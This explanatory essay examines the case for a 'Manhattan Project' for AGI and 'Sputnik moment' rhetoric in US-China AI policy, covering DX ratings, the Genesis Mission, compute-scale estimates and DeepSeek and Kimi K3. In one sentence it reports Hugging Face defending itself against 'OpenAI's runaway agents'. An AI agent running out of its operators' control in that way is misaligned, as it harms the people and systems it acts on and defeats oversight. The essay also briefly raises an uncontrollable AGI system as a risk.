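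The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project gets national priority.

Multiyear contracts matter because Congress normally appropriates money a year at a time, and a company deciding whether to build a data center wants to know that it will still have the customer when the center opens. But a long contract with a cloud company is ordinary procurement. The recommendation does not include moving researchers to a secure site, merging the companies' work or putting someone like Groves in charge.

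The recommendation also gives no budget, though a reader could take "Manhattan Project-like" to mean spending that peaks at 0.4 percent of GDP. It has no safety provision, and the commissioners don't say what should happen if the program produced a system that its builders couldn't control. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

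All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They voted on all 32 recommendations together, so the vote is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for an AGI project than it may seem. But they also agreed on which ten recommendations were most important, and the AGI project is first on that list.

Two commissioners publicly gave reasons for the recommendation. Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He added that China was racing toward AGI, a claim that many people dispute. Kuiken similarly argued at a hearing on the report that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024).

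These arguments are about the stakes and the rival. They don't show that a government program would reach AGI sooner than companies already trying to. Helberg's one suggestion about speed was to simplify the permits for data centers, which a government can do without a Manhattan Project.

### How a DX rating works

The DX rating is the part of the recommendation taken most directly from the 1940s. Wartime factories had more orders than they could fill, so the government ranked the orders. Groves got the right to use the highest rating, AAA, within days of taking over the bomb project in September 1942.

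The modern system is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and has two priority ratings. DO-rated orders go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon keeps DX for a small number of programs. In 2007, for example, it gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks that American troops needed in Iraq. A supplier can't refuse a rated order because it has already promised its output to ordinary customers. It must rearrange production if it can't otherwise deliver on time, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It also places rated orders with its own suppliers for the parts it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

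Suppose an American company can deliver 100,000 AI chips between January and March and has sold 70,000 to a cloud company, 10,000 to a university, and 20,000 to a military contractor whose order has a DO rating. A company in the AGI program then places a DX order for 60,000 chips, to arrive by the end of March. The seller fills that order first and the military contractor's second, which leaves 20,000 chips for the cloud company and the university. They have to wait for the other 60,000 they ordered, and the act protects the seller from liability for the delay. If the DX order had asked for delivery in June and the factory had spare capacity in the spring, nobody would have had to wait.

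The total is still 100,000 chips. A rating determines who gets them first. Over a longer period it may encourage suppliers to expand, but in the short run any extra chips for the program must come from other customers. The largest of those customers are AI companies, so much of the gain would come from delaying one American AI developer to help another.

The commission's broad wording makes this worse because all DX orders rank equally. If every purchase in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem" carried the rating, AI orders would come before those for cars, game consoles and most weapons, but the rating wouldn't help a seller choose between two AI companies that wanted the same chips. The Pentagon would have to pick which companies or projects deserved the rating, which the recommendation doesn't do. Most of Groves's suppliers were in the United States, but TSMC makes most of the world's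 advanced AI chips in Taiwan, where an American rating has no legal force.

### From "Manhattan Project 2" to the Genesis Mission

Congress did not set up the program, but the executive branch adopted the name. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the remark as an example of how common the comparison has become in government. That spring, the Energy Department called AI the "next Manhattan Project" on social media. The department has its own reason to like the comparison, since it inherited the laboratories that the bomb project built, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

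Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replied that the original Manhattan Project was a warning rather than a blueprint, because secrecy had suppressed the scientists' dissent and Germany had given up on a bomb by the time the work sped up. This is an argument against racing at all, and it doesn't address whether a government that decided to race would do it well.

The policy that followed was more modest than the slogans. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single AI platform. Scientists would use it to train specialized models and automate experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The partners include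 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The mission applies AI to science. Building AGI is not among its stated aims, although better chips or cheaper power from its research could eventually help someone else build it. China-US Focus describes the mission as an effort to fund the basic research that private companies neglect, and says the comparison with the bomb "just doesn't fit".

The Genesis Mission is also funded on a much smaller scale. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* points out that Congress passed several authorization acts for Apollo, whereas the Genesis Mission relies on an executive order, existing agency budgets and the phrase "subject to available appropriations". The Energy Department announced a little over $320 million for the mission in December 2025. A program that took the same share of today's economy as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year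 would cost about $122 billion a year, or about 380 times that amount.

CAFE also asks whether a president can create a program of this size without Congress. Even the secret Manhattan Project got its money through congressional leaders. In October 2026, the Genesis Mission was still critics' usual example of the White House's use of the comparison, and it had not become an AGI program.

The Genesis Mission also differs from the Manhattan Project in who owns the equipment. In 1942 the government owned the plants, and contractors such as DuPont built and ran them. In the Genesis Mission the government shares its data and laboratories with companies that own the leading models. A commentary in the South China Morning Post describes this as a decline from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". That is a little unfair to the Energy Department, which has some of the world's fastest supercomputers,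 but it reasonably describes the government's position in frontier AI.

The commission's priorities also shifted. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a single agency for what it calls economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The agency would take over export controls and sanctions from the several departments that now run them. The commissioners also applied the claim that being first is decisive to quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that they wanted a large quantum program because they believed the leader in quantum and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy.

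In March 2026 a commission research paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but warned that China could build an advantage in AI even if controls on training compute succeed. China releases many of its models openly, and companies can use them with relatively little compute. Its factories then produce industrial data that can improve the next models. If that is right, a country could build AGI first and still fall behind in using AI, and a crash program for one enormous model would have the wrong goal.

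The technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, cover China's data collection and its attempt to control every layer of the AI industry, from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counts 30 recommendations and describes AI, chips and data security as the main subjects.

By then the White House was arguing with the companies about restraint. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about letting internal and external auditors assess safety, an approach Trump has called "self-policing". He had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy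 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

The accord leaves six companies competing and asks them to check their own work. It does not pool their chips, buy their output or bring their researchers together. The commission's program would still need funding from a Congress with different priorities. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the incoming leaders were promising investigations of AI companies, chip sales and data centers.

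### How big a national project could get

The commission assumed that a government program would be faster. In July 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. (Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.) A run that large would be around 500 times the size of the largest when Berg and Ho wrote, and 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4. They thought a national project could reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend.

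They assume that the US government starts the project, that it consolidates the private sector's AI resources, and that spending on compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They take political support for granted and look mainly at physical limits. The result is therefore closer to an upper bound than a forecast, and they say they are neither predicting nor recommending such a project.

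They reach the size of the run in two ways. The first starts from money. At its peak NASA took about 0.8 percent of GDP, which would now be $244 billion a year, and they assume the project spends that much for three years. A fifth goes on things other than hardware. A dollar buys chips that can do 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and chips get 30 percent better value each year. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and a less precise number format doubles that speed. Multiplying these together gives:

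0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The second method projects how many Nvidia chips American companies will buy regardless of any government program. It gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The headline figure lies between the results of the two methods.

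Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Supplying it could have been the obstacle, since power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. They note that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and think the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority for the necessary equipment or take power from nearby plants.

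The power estimate is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Based on the calculation's own figure for a server with eight H100s, 27 million of the chips would draw about 34 gigawatts before cooling. The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts depends on chips becoming 40 percent more efficient every year and on how fully the project is assumed to use them. A chip that reaches 40 percent of its theoretical speed can still draw much more than 40 percent of its maximum power. If the real requirement were twice the estimate, planned gas plants alone would not cover it.

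Berg and Ho mention other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Heavy buying would push up prices. Engineers also have to work in sequence, testing their methods on smaller runs before they commit to a very large one, and more chips don't shorten that process as much as one would like.

No project had begun by December 2026, so the date in the estimate is mostly obsolete. The method is still useful because companies have kept buying chips, and a government that pooled them in 2027 would start with an existing stock.

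The most useful estimate in their article for the race argument is that consolidating existing compute in one organization, with no other help, would gain about a year, because the largest project would have four or five times as much compute as it otherwise would. So perhaps half of the two-year gain comes from pooling chips that companies already own.

### Who is already spending more than Apollo

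The other half of the gain depends partly on public money, and the comparison with the 1940s and 1960s has become much less favorable to a government program. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, a Tom's Hardware article based on a Financial Times count, puts the four companies' planned capital spending 77 percent above the 2025 level. Berg and Ho's figures imply a GDP of $30.5 trillion ($122 billion ÷ 0.004), so the companies' planned spending equals about 2.4 percent of GDP.

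| | Share of GDP | Amount at a GDP of $30.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies, plans for 2026 | 2.4% | $725 billion |

Stine's figure for Apollo is lower than the figure for NASA because NASA also ran other programs. On these numbers, four companies planned to spend, in a single year, a share of the economy six times the Manhattan Project's peak and three times NASA's. The entire Manhattan Project cost $30 billion to $45 billion in 2026 dollars, equal to two or three weeks of the four companies' budgets.

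The comparison is rough. GDP in 2026 is higher than the figure used here, which makes the companies' share slightly lower. Some of their spending goes to data centers in other countries, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. But the count leaves out OpenAI, xAI and every other company that builds or rents its own data centers. These corrections are unlikely to bring private spending anywhere near 0.4 percent of GDP.

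A federal program with NASA's peak share would add $244 billion to the $725 billion, an increase of about a third. One with the Manhattan Project's share would add about a sixth. The AI industry has been growing by more than that every year without a federal program. Berg and Ho also expect chips to run short before electricity does. If they are right, some of the extra money would only raise the price of chips that companies were going to buy anyway. In 1942 there was no private market in enriched uranium, so government money paid for plants that nobody else would have built.

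### Private companies and what the state could add

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks this difference spoils the whole comparison. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, October 2026) summarizes his Financial Times column, in which he says that "political economy" separates the present from the Manhattan Project. Businessmen are in charge now, rather than scientists or soldiers, and he sees their technology as the product of "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He also thinks the analogy is too comforting, because people who invoke it remember a scientific triumph in a just war and tend to leave out Hiroshima.

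In the column, which Al Bayan ran in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, Tooze calls the Manhattan Project the model of technocratic industrial policy and says it opened an era of large-scale, publicly funded university research. AI came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when research spending was moving from government to business. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash, then raised money from Wall Street as the race to AGI became more expensive. Tooze grants that private contractors took much of the $5.5 trillion that the United States spent on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, and that they lobbied for the spending to continue. But the government was still the customer and decided what they built.

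AI is therefore harder to stop than the Manhattan Project was. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that took over the AI companies would take on their debts and have to deal with their shareholders and everyone else whose savings were invested in them. Roosevelt did not face these problems when he approved the plants at Oak Ridge.

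Tooze's account of where the technology came from, though, doesn't settle who could now develop it fastest. His complaint about conflicts of interest could even support a public program, since officials would at least not own shares in the result. Gibbons similarly worries about single executives deciding whether to release a dangerous model, and compares their position to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which makes most Americans uncomfortable. A president who also controlled the only AGI program would hold both powers, so nationalization would not solve the problem she describes.

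Some advocates accept that AI is a private industry and want the state to add what companies can't. Charles Ferguson (2025), a technology investor and not the historian Niall Ferguson, called for a "public-private strategic mobilization on the scale of the Manhattan Project" after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. He blames the industry's own "arrogance, shortsightedness, and greed" for weakening the West's lead. His view of the companies is compatible with much of what Tooze says about them, but he draws the opposite conclusion. A state could plausibly add power, permits, security and pooled compute.

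A government program could certainly help with power. Utilities and turbine makers have long waiting lists, and a priority rating would move AI projects up them while making other customers wait longer. It could also speed up permits, but that would be harder because many of the objections to data centers come from people who live near them. Berg and Ho remark that the Manhattan Project simply forced homeowners to move, but Groves could do that in secret during a world war. In November 2026, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate, and Lau and colleagues report that many of the winners had promised to act on the issue. A federal program that overrode local opposition might save a year on a site but lose its funding at the next election.

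Security justifies government involvement, but it is a poor argument for speed, since even Aschenbrenner expects security measures to slow research down. Much of the security work also lies outside the laboratories. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Customs officers and export control staff, whom the commission wanted to reinforce in the same 2024 report, can investigate such cases without an AGI program.

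That leaves pooled compute, the only contribution that would take a government to force on rival companies, and the only one whose value has been estimated. The estimated gain of a year is substantial if a few months could be decisive, but it refers to growth in the largest training run, and nobody knows how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result. A merged project would avoid duplicated work, but it would also stop competitors from trying different approaches at the same time. Groves had to pay for that variety, whereas today's companies provide it by competing. To keep it, a single project would have to reserve a large share of its chips for rival teams, which would shrink the training run that the estimate describes.

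## The "Sputnik moment" and what its users ask for

People who call for a new Manhattan Project argue from what would happen if a rival were first to build a technology that nobody has yet. Someone who declares a Sputnik moment is reacting to the shock of something a rival has already done in public, and infers that the country is behind and must mobilize. The Sputnik argument doesn't require any view on what AGI would do or whether anyone could control it. Of the five premises of the race argument, it supports only the one about China, and mostly the part about China's chances of being first.

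How shocked people are depends on what they expected, so a shock may only show that they weren't paying attention. A rival can also shock people by catching up while it is still behind. Even a real feat is limited evidence. The Soviet satellites of 1957 were much heavier than the one the United States had planned, which was good evidence that Soviet rockets could lift more, but poor evidence of a Soviet lead in science generally or of the missile gap that Americans wrongly feared.

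A country that really is behind also has to know why before it can choose a remedy. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik, before any of the new agencies existed, because the Army already had a rocket that could reach orbit. The student loans and research money that followed may have been good policy, but they did not close that gap.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

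In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, describes AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go as China's Sputnik moment. AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned British company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Kai-Fu Lee writes that more than 280 million people in China watched that match. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. Kai-Fu Lee compares the AI plan that China's State Council issued that July to President Kennedy's call for a Moon landing.

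AlphaGo could only play Go, so its victories were weak evidence of a general lead in AI. China probably was behind at the time, but there were better reasons to think so. It is also unclear how much the shock influenced the plan, which was released less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. Governments rarely write such documents that fast, so officials had probably started earlier, and the matches may have helped them get attention and money.

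The plan, China's response to its own Sputnik moment, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It alarmed Americans, who began to expect a Sputnik moment of their own. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies the plan's release as the origin of American fears of losing an AI race. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

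### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, it did about as well at math and coding as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Anyone could download R1 for free, and DeepSeek's chatbot soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store.

On January 26 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "DeepSeek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", according to NTD's *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies*. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, repeated the phrase on the Senate floor the next day (Schumer 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Record). He made the whole argument a day later in a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said DeepSeek had done something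 "few could have imagined", which made it "all but official" that China was catching up. He argued that if America fell behind on AI, it would fall behind everywhere, and that China reaching AGI first would be much worse, so Congress had to pass legislation and invest.

Schumer said China was catching up, not that it was ahead. This makes his argument more defensible than the "Sputnik moment" label suggests, since a shrinking lead can be a good reason to act before it disappears. But he didn't explain why a cheap and capable chatbot should change anyone's estimate of who will build AGI. Policy analyst Adam Thierer made a stronger claim about R1 in his R Street testimony to Congress, that China "has caught up". Republican Senator Mike Rounds told Bloomberg Government, in *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, that the United States was "on the right track".

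The reported cost of about $6 million caused much of the shock, because some comparable American models had cost more than $100 million. The figure actually comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. It covers the computer chips for V3's training run and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments.

Tim Fist, who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, gave a House subcommittee a more careful comparison that April (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed about as well and had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. He estimated that training Claude would have taken about 20,000 of DeepSeek's chips for three months, while V3 took about 2,000. DeepSeek had therefore cut the cost by a factor of ten, but the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already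 falling about fourfold every year across the industry. Fist concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend.

By his own numbers, V3 seems to have been further ahead of the trend than that. If costs fall fourfold each year, they fall about 2.5 times in eight months (4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5). V3 was ten times cheaper, so it beat the trend by a factor of about four, or one year of normal progress. The estimate for Claude is uncertain, but even if Claude used only half as much computing as estimated, DeepSeek was still about six months ahead of the trend on cost. That is impressive engineering, but a much smaller achievement than the impression that a Chinese startup had done for $6 million what American companies needed billions to do.

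Fist also estimated that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the state of the art, based on the same comparison between V3 and Claude. R1 was closer. It came out only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, although companies can finish a model well before they release it.

The market reaction is even weaker evidence that the United States was behind. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) attributes this to fears that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips. Lower demand would have hurt Nvidia's shareholders, but cheaper AI would have helped every American company that used it. Trump made this point, calling the news "a positive" because American companies could spend less and get the same result. The fear about demand also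 turned out to be wrong, since the largest American technology companies then greatly increased their spending.

Fist called the Sputnik analogy "technically misleading" for two further reasons. The Soviet Union built its satellite with its own closed technology, whereas DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips and a model design that Google researchers had invented. DeepSeek also gave its models away, so American engineers could study them and copy what worked.

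### Kimi K3 and the claims of 2026

By June 2025 the phrase had spread well beyond AI. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) asked contributors to consider fields from quantum computing and biotechnology to flying cars. If any impressive Chinese product can be a Sputnik moment, a listener learns very little from the label about how far behind the United States is or in which field.

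The strongest candidate of 2026 was Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July. It topped the model-comparison platform Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Arena's chief executive said K3 might be the biggest release of the year. *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026) reports that two days after the launch, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to suspend new subscriptions. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one DeepSeek got. *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also reports that K3 cost more to use than any earlier Chinese model, but about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) found that this time analysts expected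 demand for computing to keep rising.

Nobody outside Moonshot knew exactly how it had built K3. American officials and Anthropic accused it of distilling American models, which Moonshot denied. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that it had also used Nvidia chips in violation of export controls. If both accusations are true, K3 is partly evidence of what China can take from American companies, which calls for quite different policies than if neither is true and K3 shows how well Chinese engineers can do without those companies.

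Prominent commentators offered explanations within about a day. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, warned about American regulation, while the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when Chinese ones spent far less, and he wanted Congress to investigate. Sacks had made a similar argument about R1 eighteen months earlier, saying it showed that Trump was right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI.

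The columnist Catherine Thorbecke used the phrase more narrowly. In *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*, she argued that the United States was falling behind in open models, which anyone can download and run, and should build more of its own. Her version of the argument is better than most because she identifies a specific gap and proposes a remedy that addresses it. She also opposed a ban on Chinese models in the column, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). She argued that developers in other countries would keep using them, and noted that Hugging Face had recently used one to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents.

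### The remedies

The remedies also conflict. Schumer later attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, saying it would help China win the race (*Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*). Amodei also thinks selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". But Sacks cited the need to win the race when he defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepts controls on the most advanced chips but wants more of the world to use American technology. Senator Ted Cruz, speaking at the same event as Su, argued that beating China should come before regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Han's *Reacting to DeepSeek, US Senate bill would separate US and China efforts*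 calls Senator Josh Hawley's proposal to ban imports of Chinese AI technology one of the most expansive responses to DeepSeek.

Not all of these people used the word "Sputnik", but they all argued from the claim that China was close behind or ahead. Each remedy also depends on another claim, and the shock is weak evidence for it.

| Remedy | Who wanted it | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
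| Tighter controls on chip exports | Schumer, Amodei, Fist | China can't replace American chips soon |
| Wider chip exports | Sacks, Su | Countries that buy American chips will stay with American technology |
| Lighter regulation | Sacks, Cruz | Rules are what slow American companies down |
| Public research money | Fist | Companies neglect research that the country needs |
| A different immigration policy | Khosla | The United States is losing researchers it could keep |
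| More open American models | Thorbecke | Developers will choose them over Chinese ones |
| Military AI contracts | Wang, Palantir | Armed forces gain more from using AI quickly than from having the best model |
| Manhattan-scale mobilization | Charles Ferguson | The government can add something that companies can't |

Charles Ferguson's case for mobilization doesn't depend on a shock. He wrote in Project Syndicate that a Chinese model as good as American ones "should come as no surprise", because it was the predictable result of Western policy failures. If he is right, the case for a Manhattan-scale response was just as strong before R1 appeared.

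Of the proposed remedies, lighter regulation least resembles what the United States did after Sputnik. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, as quoted in The Hill, says the United States must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and building data centers faster, but the United States won the space race with a new federal agency and a lot of public money. The space race therefore isn't evidence for deregulation, though deregulation might still be good for AI companies.

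Fist made one proposal that does follow from being surprised. DeepSeek had published its research, and people knew it used American chips, yet it caught Washington off guard. He therefore wanted a government team of technical experts who could predict what foreign models would do before they made headlines. Such a team would be useful whether China was ahead or behind, and it would cost very little compared with anything else in the table.

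### Talent and steady research money

Burnham and Fixler (2025) argue in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* that Americans have misunderstood their own history. Burnham and Fixler work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China. They attribute the bomb to decades of investment in basic science and an open scientific culture that attracted Europe's best physicists, rather than to a three-year dash. They think China is now applying this lesson while the United States risks forgetting it.

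Their point about talent is well supported. Szilard and Fermi were both refugees from fascist Europe, and Germany had driven out many of the physicists it would have needed for its own program. But they overstate the government's role in prewar science. The federal government spent little on basic physics in the 1930s, and it was slow to fund even Fermi's experiments. Large, regular federal research budgets came mostly after the bomb, and partly because of it.

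The response to Sputnik fits their argument better because it funded graduate study and basic research. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is a good modern example of what worries them. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, turned down a job at Apple, and started his company in China, partly because of government and investor support there.

Fellowships take years to produce researchers. A student who got one in 1958 would have finished a doctorate in the early or middle 1960s, and someone who expects AGI within two or three years can't wait that long. Letting in foreign researchers who already have doctorates would work much faster. Steady research funding makes the most sense for people who expect a long contest, and they don't need a Sputnik moment to justify it.

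### How companies used the China race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a co-author studied how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to get the policies they want. The co-author described much of the evidence in Transformer, which Hashim edits. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 comments on the administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times, including to argue for weaker copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in Google's comments.

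Companies that sell to the military made the same case. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In roughly the same period, Scale AI won a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

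According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

This is good evidence that companies use the race to argue for what they already want, but weaker evidence that the argument works. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway, because the technology was improving quickly. Companies also disagree about policy: Nvidia has opposed the export controls that Anthropic supports, so the race argument alone can't explain which company gets its way. Still, Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a columnist who thought K3 could be a "gift" to American AI companies, because it would strengthen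 their case against regulation.

Someone who believes in the race can correctly reply that a claim isn't false just because the speaker benefits from it. The Transformer article concedes that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Lyndon Johnson saw a political advantage in Sputnik, but the satellite was really in orbit. The critics have backers too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation focused partly on catastrophic risks. Under its former name, the foundation also funded two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's export controls.

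A speaker's vested interest matters more when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Anyone could download R1 and test it, so it made little difference that Andreessen invests in AI companies. Altman's 2017 claim was about a secret program, so his listeners had good reason to want more than his word. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a stronger claim by Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the story of a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A study of American lobbying can't establish this, because the claim depends on what Chinese officials and companies are doing.

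### How Chinese state media answer

Chinese state media first treated R1 as a triumph. Liu and Widder compared official statements and online discussions about DeepSeek in China and the United States, and found that the state news agency Xinhua described R1 as coming out of nowhere to put China in the lead. Each government also saw the model as confirming what it already believed about chips. A House committee took it as evidence that export controls were leaking and needed tightening, while Xinhua said it had shattered the illusion that controls could hold China back. Chinese engineers on the discussion site Zhihu celebrated R1 but were more cautious, pointing out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

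The state-run *Global Times* adapted the Sputnik comparison in June 2026, after the Chinese company Zhipu released a coding model called GLM-5.2. *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) explained that "DeepSeek moment" borrows the logic of "Sputnik moment" and describes a team with limited resources overturning assumptions about the American lead. It presented GLM-5.2, which ranked second in the world on a coding leaderboard, as another such moment, and said that "nothing" could stop this from happening again.

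Two weeks after republishing that article, People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, rejected the comparison. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) blamed it on Western analysts "still confined by Cold War mentality" and traced the DeepSeek moment to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony and shared benefit. It contrasted Soviet and American secrecy with China's willingness to share its technology. The contrast has some basis, since DeepSeek and Zhipu give their models away, but Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to do so, including the chance to win users abroad while they have fewer chips than their American rivals.

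Both articles criticize American restrictions on chips, which gives Chinese state media their own interest in how people interpret R1. Global Times argued that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing companies to become more efficient, and reported that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips had risen from about 10 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2026. The controls may well have accelerated Chinese chipmaking, but progress under them doesn't show that Chinese companies would have built worse models without them. DeepSeek's founder, whom Fist quotes, said that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

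## Is China racing to AGI?

In both precedents, the rival that Americans feared was behind. Germany had given up on a wartime bomb before the Manhattan Project built its first factories, and the Soviet Union had a handful of long-range missiles when American officials expected hundreds. These errors don't show that Americans are wrong about China now, but both began with a guess about what a rival would do with its abilities, and people who say that China is racing to AGI often make the same kind of guess.

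### How the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb program's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what his physicists knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence on the German program. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and that their government would act on their advice. HistoryNet gives firmer grounds for fear, including Germany's two-year head start in uranium research and its quick repair of the Norwegian heavy-water plant after an Allied attack.

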